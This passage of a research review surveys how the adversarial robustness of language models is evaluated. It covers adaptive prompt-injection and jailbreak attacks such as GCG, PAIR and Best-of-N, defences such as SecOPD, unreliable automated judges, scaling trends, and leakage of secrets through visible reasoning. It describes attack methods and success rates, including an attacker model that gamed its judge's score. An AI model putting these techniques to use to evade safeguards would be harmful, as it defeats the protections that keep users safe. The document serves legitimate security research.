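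People were still the best attackers. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search tried, the contestants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This overstates the difference because it compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The results do not show that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them are bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, though these systems can handle fewer kinds of task. The success rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because they did not all face the same tests.

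### Defences tested adaptively since then

The strongest challenge to a pessimistic reading comes from Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*. Earlier training methods graded a model's whole answer. If the answer completed the user's task and then obeyed the planted instruction as well, one grade had to cover both parts. SecOPD grades every token. The model being trained reads a document containing an injection and writes an answer *z*. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same document without the injection, and the grade for token *t* is

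$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(z_t \mid \text{attacked input}, z_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that a model gives to the token and *z*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the answer so far. Words that the original model would have been unlikely to write without the injection get a low grade, and training makes them rarer.

Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave it ten attempts at each of 1,024 test cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 97.9% of cases with no defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 9.0% with SecOPD. A simpler adaptive attack had succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version only 5.5% of the time, so even a test described as adaptive can be far too weak.

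The researchers see this result as a challenge to the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure", though they do not claim to have solved prompt injection. The evidence is much weaker for assistants that use tools, because they tested these only with AgentDojo's fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that a low success rate for that attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

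Other recent results support the pessimists. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. But secrets are an easy case for such code, because the developer knows what to look for.

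In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attackers could sometimes make a model translate a text or write a haiku instead of doing its task, but they never got it to authorise an action. A separate, mathematically proved boundary controlled authorisation.

Low attack success rates can also come from weak attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, with its defence, the average success rates of six adaptive attacks were 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. Without any defence, the rates were still only about 32% and 14%. The attacks may have been poor, or the models may have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions. Yin and colleagues left the small Meta-SecAlign model out of their AgentDojo tests because it was so bad at using tools.

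A similar doubt applies to the defence in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which labels every token with its source and prevents attackers from changing the labels. It reduced the success rates of two white-box attacks from around 50% to 1.4% and 0.9%. However, both attacks search for strings that trigger the model, and at least one uses the gradient method that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable. An attacker who cannot change the labels may still find text that the model obeys despite its label.

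### When the judge is a language model

Jailbreak tests usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of defence.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with the majority verdicts of people on 596 answers. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar precision, between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

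If 100 of 200 answers are harmful, the true attack success rate is 50%. With these figures, the classifier would flag about 117 answers, giving a measured rate of 58%. The chat model with the lowest recall would flag about seven, giving a measured rate of less than 4%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for automated judges. The study ran five common attacks on four open-weight models, and people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other automated judges did little better than chance at separating the harmful answers from the harmless ones. Judges would look better on a full set of answers, because the study left out those that the first judge had passed, most of which were plain refusals. But a reported attack success rate counts the flagged answers, so errors among them matter most.

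These errors favour attacks that make many attempts. One of the five, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten in 10,000. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimously wrong.

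Human labels also have limits. In this study, an answer counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work.

An attacker can also manipulate the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that added text could greatly inflate a judge's scores, and that robustness depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. An attack trained on a judge's scores can also inflate them by accident. One of Nasr and colleagues' trained attackers learned to repeat a phrase many times because that raised its score, although this showed nothing about the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues add that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers.

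### Lost usefulness and changing models

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of how much less useful the defence makes the model. Yin and colleagues tested seven defences on a small Qwen model and found that those that left the model useful were easy to break, while the more robust ones also blocked harmless material.

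An average score can hide the damage a defence does to a model's usefulness. SecOPD averaged 88.1% over seven tests of usefulness, the same as the undefended model. Peng and colleagues then examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model was marked as solving. In 20 of them, the defended model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. Only four answers contained faulty mathematical reasoning, and another 12 were correct but the scoring program had marked them wrong. A user would probably care about the 20 switched or garbled answers more than the average suggests.

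Defences are harder to evaluate in closed models. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update these models without notice and surround them with filters that outsiders cannot see. Suppose one team's attacks on a model succeed 60% of the time in March, and another team's succeed only 20% of the time in June. The company may have improved the model, changed a filter or blocked the wording that the first team published. The second team may also have been worse at attacking it.

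*A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided closed models partly because of such changes, and partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. Secrecy may make a system harder to attack in practice, but it also keeps out the researchers who would find its faults. Rando and colleagues think secrecy may make a system appear safer while making it harder to understand whether the system is secure.

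Even with a stable model, small test sets and inconsistent methods can add enough noise to hide the effect a researcher wants to measure. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that this noise sometimes makes a fair comparison impossible.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

No test can show that every attack will fail. Nasr and colleagues say that the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

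1. **A claim that someone could refute.** It needs a threat model, a limit on attempts and a definition of success.
2. **Attackers who know the defence.** They should use several kinds of search and start afresh for each defence, as Peng and colleagues did and as *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also does. People should attack it as well, beginning with its inventors, who are in the best position to know its weak points.
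3. **Evidence that the attacks are strong.** They should succeed against the undefended model and against defences already known to be broken. A graph of success against the number of attempts shows whether the search had levelled off or was still improving when it stopped. It also gives a first idea of what an attack costs.
4. **A checked judge.** Researchers should report its precision and recall on a sample labelled by people, and correct the attack success rate for its errors.
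5. **Usefulness measured on the same system.** The filter settings and model version should match those in the security test, and someone should read a sample of the failures.
6. **Something others can attack.** That means published code and weights where possible. For a closed model, it means at least the exact version, the settings and the dates of the test.

SecOPD comes closest to this standard among the newer defences. Its code and model are public, and it was tested against an attacker trained specifically against it. However, Peng and colleagues have not yet reported an adaptive attack on it while it uses tools.

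## Do larger models become harder to attack?

Developers have made language models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. If larger models were also more robust, security would improve without anyone working on it. For models trained on small photographs, more computation has improved robustness only slowly, and there seems to be a limit to how much it can help. For language models, there are three separate questions.

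- Does a larger model resist attacks better if nobody has trained it to?
- Does adversarial training work better on a larger model?
- If the attacker and the defender both keep spending more, who gains?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied all three on the same models.

### Size without safety training

Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of ten open-weight models that share a design and a training set of about 300 billion tokens but differ greatly in size. Differences in robustness between these models are therefore probably due to size. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family whose developer has disclosed less about its training.

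Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and training the model on 20,000 labelled examples. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Classification allows a fair comparison across sizes because even the smallest Pythia model, which is too small to hold a useful conversation, sorts 98% of emails correctly into spam and ordinary mail. It also makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked. Of the inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack, they counted how many it got wrong afterwards.

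The six classification tasks were spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. All three attacks add mostly meaningless text to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random strings. GCG has white-box access and uses gradients to improve a string of ten tokens step by step. BEAST has black-box access and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time.

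The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

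In a seventh test, which put harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, robustness rose steadily with size. Those versions had already been through safety training, however, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the requests and the largest refused 98%.

Newer tests on other models are just as mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), published in October, compared seven open-weight models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate, where −1 would mean that every larger model was harder to break. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 12% of the time. Jailbreaks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 17.2% of the time on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion.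 Because the two are almost the same size, something else must explain most of that difference, and the obvious candidate is how their developers trained them.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. All three came from the same developer, and they had 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but an attack that inserts sentences into the text worked better the larger the model was.

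### Adversarial training at different sizes

Developers rarely release a chatbot without safety training, so the effect of size on adversarial training matters more in practice. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack 200 new examples, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They strengthened the attack with each round.

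After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes so much more computation on a larger model that small models reached that level with less computation overall. Part of the larger models' advantage came from starting out more robust. Within each family, training improved models of all sizes at about the same rate, so the initial gap stayed about the same.

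Howe and colleagues then tried attacks that the training had not included.

| Attack after training against GCG strings at the end of the input | Does the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| GCG with more search steps, same position | Yes, at every size |
| BEAST, same position | Yes, at every size |
| GCG, string placed 90% of the way through | Mostly for larger models; slowly or hardly at all for some smaller ones |
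| GCG, string placed at the start | Not reliably at any size |

The last result is the most worrying, although the team ran that test only once per model because it was expensive. A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would also ignore it at the beginning. The models seem to have learned something narrower, and a real attacker can put the gibberish wherever it works. However, the partial success with the third attack suggests that larger models generalise further from what they have seen.

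Training the models against a weak attack, random strings, helped less. It cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger models had already learned the simple lessons available from random strings.

### When both sides spend more

Attacks become more successful in a regular way as the attacker spends more. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the results lie close to

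$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. While successes are rare, this means that ρ is roughly proportional to κ^*a*. If *a* were 1, ten times the computation would bring ten times as many successes. Larger models often have a smaller *a*, though not for every task and attack.

Adversarial training puts the attacker at an initial disadvantage. Before this training, an attack on the Pythia spam classifiers succeeded about half the time when it used a millionth of the computation originally used to train the model. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as the attack, or one part in 100,000 of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

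To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input (*A*), and how this changes with the computation spent on adversarial training (*D*). With both on logarithmic scales, the points for each model lie near a straight line of slope *s*, so that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

At a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs. All the measured slopes were below 1. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, the defender would need 100 times more compute to force the attacker to use 10 times more, since 100^0.5 = 10. The slopes were even lower when defenders faced a kind of attack they had not trained against.

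The slope compares growth rates, not the total compute each side uses. A developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in this calculation has to run a new attack for every input. The training might therefore be worthwhile for a service that faces millions of attacks, even at a slope of 0.5.

Defenders might still gain the advantage with very large models. In the team's results, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so the same amount of defence compute forces an attacker to use more compute. A defender who trains one model for longer moves along a line with a slope below 1, but one who also switches to a larger model moves to a higher line. If larger models keep raising the line, the compute needed to attack could eventually grow faster than the compute needed to defend.

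Predicting that defenders would take the lead at larger sizes requires a long extrapolation. The measured Pythia models span a factor of about 1,500 in size, and a model with a trillion parameters would be 86 times larger than the biggest. Howe and colleagues do not estimate the size at which defenders would take the lead, and no model they tested had reached it. Their main chart covers one model family on one task, spam detection, with the same attack in training and testing. It does not cover an attacker who moves the adversarial string to the start of the email.

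The compute needed for attack and defense could also change for reasons unrelated to model size. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG uses a lot of compute to produce training examples, and that defenders might need less if they used methods that alter a model's internal representations instead of its input. Attackers are also looking for methods that need less compute.

### What it costs to break a model

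Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June, measured the cost of jailbreaks directly. They put 200 harmful requests to a model and allowed each attack up to ten attempts per request. After each attempt, they recorded the share of requests that had succeeded so far (*R*) and the average computation used per request (*C*). Plotting *R* against *C* gives a risk-compute curve. Their main measure is the cost at which the curve reaches 50%:

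$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

where λ is the number of attempts allowed.

One study compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 under three attacks. One of the attacks, PAIR, has another language model rewrite the request after each failure. Another, JailBroken, inserts the request into a template chosen at random from eight. The study measured compute in trillions of FLOPs.

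| Attack | Cost at 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Rise in cost | Success within ten attempts, smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradients) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99%, 73% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99%, 97% |
| JailBroken (templates) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99%, 94% |

The 20-fold rise for GCG overstates the gain in security, because much of it comes from the compute needed to run a larger model. Each GCG step runs the target on 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so a step can take up to 15 times as much compute even if the larger model is no better at resisting the attack.

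The drop in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance because it is based on attempts rather than FLOPs. But the attack ran GCG for only ten steps, and GCG typically takes 500, according to Nasr and colleagues, so a longer attack might well close the gap.

For template attacks, the judge's compute hides some of the effect of model size, because the judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the same compute whichever model is under attack. The absolute compute figures are also uncertain, because at the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, a single call to the judge should take about 29 trillion FLOPs, more than their total for breaking the smallest model. The attack success rates do not depend on these compute figures, and a rate of 94% is hardly better for the defender than 99%.

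All of these attacks take little compute. A GCG run on all 200 requests took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor, or three minutes per request. Attackers can also search for strings on a small model and use them against a larger one. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests when sent to Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 16 times its size. With more searching on the small model, however, the success rate levelled off well below half.

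A model's training can matter more than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the stage in which the model imitates example answers. The success rate rose to 67% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. All three versions have the same number of parameters, and developers normally release the final one.

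Safety training also had uneven results. PAIR's success rate was 75% against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, down from 98% against the original, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were all written in natural language. Even within the safety-trained model, template attacks needed only about a fifth as much computation to break the easiest category of harm as the hardest.

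### The gap between attacker and target

A target's size might matter less if attackers are also getting more capable models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacking model and the target. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so that they would act as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. For each pair, they ran conversational attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts each, and kept the result of the most successful attack.

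They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, in an almost straight line. Success against a given target fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. The curve they fitted is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,[\mathrm{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{target's score})] + b$$

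where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the middle values across targets are *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how well human attackers would do, assuming that a human attacker scores 89.8%. Under the formula, that attacker would break a target scoring 62% on about 89% of requests, an equally capable target on 31%, and a target scoring 95% on 11%. If the forecast is right, human testers will find fewer successful attacks as models improve. The formula also implies that each stronger open-weight model makes systems already in use less safe, because attackers can download it.

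The forecast depends on several doubtful assumptions. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure a model's size or safety training, and newer models tend to be larger and have more safety training. The team left four early Llama models out of the forecast because they were much more robust than their scores predicted, which the team suspects was due to unusually heavy safety training. An attacker's score also doesn't reflect how it was trained to attack. For example, PISmith's attacker did far better against Meta-SecAlign than one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

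Human attackers also practise and share what they find. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four attacks don't cover everything a human tester might try. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers an extreme case of a capable target losing to a much weaker attacker. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any person. The opponent won 97% of its games after using less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI.

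The attacking program's main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined whether the weakness could be fixed. Go should be one of the easiest places to fix it, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program's whole purpose is to beat an opponent, and human beginners can learn to avoid the trick. The team trained new attackers against each of three defences. These attackers could query the program's network but not see its weights.

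- **Training on the known attack.** KataGo's developer added positions based on the ring attack to its training games. The program then defended well against the original attacker. A new one won 91% of games with a different trick, using 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the team trained an attacker, retrained the program to beat it, and started again. The final program beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
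- **A different kind of network.** The team replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board in another way. Ring attacks beat that too.

Letting the program examine more positions before each move made it harder to beat, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the program had to learn each one separately. Similarly, the language models that had learned to resist strings at the end of an input failed when the string moved to the start. As Howe and colleagues also found, attacking took less computation than defending. In these experiments, from 2022 to 2024, a successful attack on a defended program took about 5% to 26% of the computation spent on the program.

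The FAR.AI essay left open a more hopeful possibility. A Go program is superhuman at one thing but has odd gaps, such as trouble with careful counting, that a system with broader abilities might not have.

### Frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute found little sign that more capable frontier language models are harder to attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

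Panfilov and colleagues had found a much closer fit (R² = 0.83) between a target's capability and its resistance, after leaving out the four early Llama models. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that they used language models as attackers, many of them less capable than the targets, while AISI used attacks written by people. A more capable target may well resist weak attackers better without being any safer from strong ones.

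AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a way to get one system to answer forbidden biology questions, and more than seven hours to do the same with another system released within six months of the first. They eventually succeeded with every system they tested. Capability can even help the attacker, for instance when a model can interpret an unusual language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

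*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers at Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. It reports on a large competition in which people planted instructions for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. However, 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. This is only weak evidence that larger models are harder to attack, because the closed models may be larger but also have different training and possibly extra filters.

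Robustness can fall from one version of a model to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and used a panel of judges to confirm the harmful answers. It counted 1,315 from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was tested with half as many attack families. On the attacks used on all three, Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement. Each model had different weak points, so a single score would hide some of the change.

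Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts from the family of attacks that worked best against it. But successful attacks usually needed only one or two steps, so failures took little effort to find. At millions of conversations a day, even a low success rate could regularly produce harmful answers.

A successful jailbreak may also be more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and measured how much the models' performance fell on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. A developer could therefore halve the number of successful attacks on its next model and still leave attackers with more useful help than before.

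## Does letting a model reason for longer make it more robust?

Besides training a bigger model, a developer can use more computation (inference-time compute) each time a trained model answers a question. A reasoning model does this by writing intermediate steps, called its reasoning or chain of thought, before its final answer. The question and the steps written so far are the input for what the model writes next. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much inference-time compute as writing 100.

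Longer reasoning might improve security because the model can compare a request with its rules before it answers. In an example from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), one of OpenAI's o1 models had to calculate 66 × 53 and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker had filled the block with similar problems, each followed by the answer 42. In its reasoning, the model identified the pattern and considered answering 42, then returned to the instruction to ignore the block, did the multiplication and answered 3,498.

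If longer reasoning made models more robust in general, it would avoid two drawbacks of adversarial training. The developer would not have to foresee the attacks, and the model would get better at ordinary tasks instead of worse.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini. Both models are now old, and neither had adversarial training for these tasks. The team varied how much the models reasoned and, in most tests, how strong the attack was.

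| Task | What the attacker wanted | What made the attack stronger | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | The answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer | More false examples, or more attempts by an attacker program (up to 25) | Success fell, towards zero with false examples |
| The same, with white-box access | The same | More "soft tokens", or more steps spent optimising them | Success usually fell, but enough soft tokens still worked |
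| Answering a question from a web page | The word "COMPROMISED" | More planted instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | An answer that breaks the rules | Not varied | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests reworded by an attacker program | Information relevant to the original request | More attempts (up to 25) | Little or none |
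| Labelling altered photographs | A wrong label | Not varied | Success fell slightly |

Soft tokens are lists of numbers that an attacker feeds into a model in place of words. Users of a closed model can't do this, but it lets researchers optimize attacks with gradients as directly as they do on images.

More reasoning did not always make the model more robust. When the attacker wanted the model to give an answer seven times the correct one, the attack succeeded more often with a little reasoning than with almost none. The team think the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

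Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The success rate per attempt therefore fell from about 9% at the lowest level to 4% at the highest. This is a real improvement, but a patient attacker can offset it by making about twice as many attempts.

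### Rules that don't settle the case

The attacker program that reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules rather than the reasoning. Many of the requests were for information that also has harmless uses, and early on the program usually tried removing any sign of bad intent. Answering the reworded request might not break OpenAI's rules, but the automated judge counted the answer as a success because it compared it with the original request.

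Putting requests in the past tense had a similar effect. Attacks with many false examples succeeded up to 25% of the time with the reworded requests, compared with less than 5% with the original wording. In one supposed failure, the model described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, but the team did not consider the answer illicit.

The explanation is plausible, but the problem remains for developers, because an attacker who gets useful information through an innocent-sounding request still has it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but cannot close a loophole. They say a safe response requires that the rules cover the case and that the model can tell instructions from data, knows the rules, and can apply them to unfamiliar inputs. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

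### When the attacker can see the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from users, but users can see the reasoning of open-weight models and some commercial services. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested how this visibility affects robustness, using 12 open-weight models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cut the model off when it reached the budget, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

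The open models behaved much like o1 when judged only by their final answers. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. These tests were fairly easy, because the prompts spelled out the rule, the attacks were fixed in advance, and one planted instruction only asked what books are made of.

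The team then checked the reasoning for forbidden content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. In tests with planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning passed about 90% of the time at 100 tokens but less than 20% at 16,000. Its score for protecting secrets fell by roughly 60%, and scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

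Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden, such as part of a secret, whatever came before it. The chance that at least one forbidden token appears in *L* tokens is then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk per token is doubtful, since a later slip may be very unlikely once the model's reasoning has firmly settled on refusing. But part of the argument holds without that assumption, because a secret that has appeared in visible reasoning stays exposed whatever the model writes afterwards.

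How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password or dangerous instructions can take them from the reasoning even if the model refuses in its final answer. Planting instructions in a document usually works only if the final answer changes, so Wu and colleagues consider the steep fall in robustness on that test less worrying.

Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem. In a public contest, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some newer models also use tools while they reason, so they can take a harmful action before answering. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models in that test had no built-in ability to call tools while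 reasoning, so the result shows only that the danger is possible.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Extra reasoning also did little to protect o1 against altered photographs. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images changed by up to 16/255 to fool image-text models, the most reasoning tested cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). They argue that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. If they are right, adversarial training should increase the benefit of reasoning, because it makes attacked inputs more familiar.

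One of their examples shows how longer reasoning can fail to help. Three image-text models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the subject from each description alone. The model without adversarial training described the photograph as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The model with the most adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude correctly identified the coot from this description only when it reasoned for longer.

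In a white-box experiment, the team asked the same three models about an object's colour, shape or texture and counted the steps a gradient attack needed to force a wrong answer. These models do not reason at length, so the team added computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt. The attack could change each pixel by up to 64/255.

| Model | Adversarial training | Steps without the sentence | Sentence given once | Sentence given five times |
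|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Delta2, the most robust model, gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the paper's example, the repeated sentence told the model the object's true shape. Most of Delta2's gain came from reading the sentence once, which gave it new information as well as more to process. The further gain from four repetitions is within the margin of error.

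The tests with written reasoning are closer to normal use. On Attack-Bard, reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But with 200 photographs, the gains are 13, 19 and 22 extra correct answers, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from two much larger models without adversarial training, which gained only 0.5 and 5 points.

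The team also tested a model trained to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Thousands of tokens of reasoning barely helped it against altered photographs at first, but helped significantly after the team gave its image network light adversarial training. The versions trained on the smallest alterations were more robust at the start but gained less from reasoning. The team suggest that training had already provided most of the possible gain.

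### Which conditions reconcile the results

Wu and colleagues reproduce the OpenAI result for final answers but find the reverse for the reasoning itself. These findings are compatible, since both can be true of the same model on the same input. Longer reasoning is safer when only the final answer can do harm, but riskier when someone can read the reasoning or the model can act during it.

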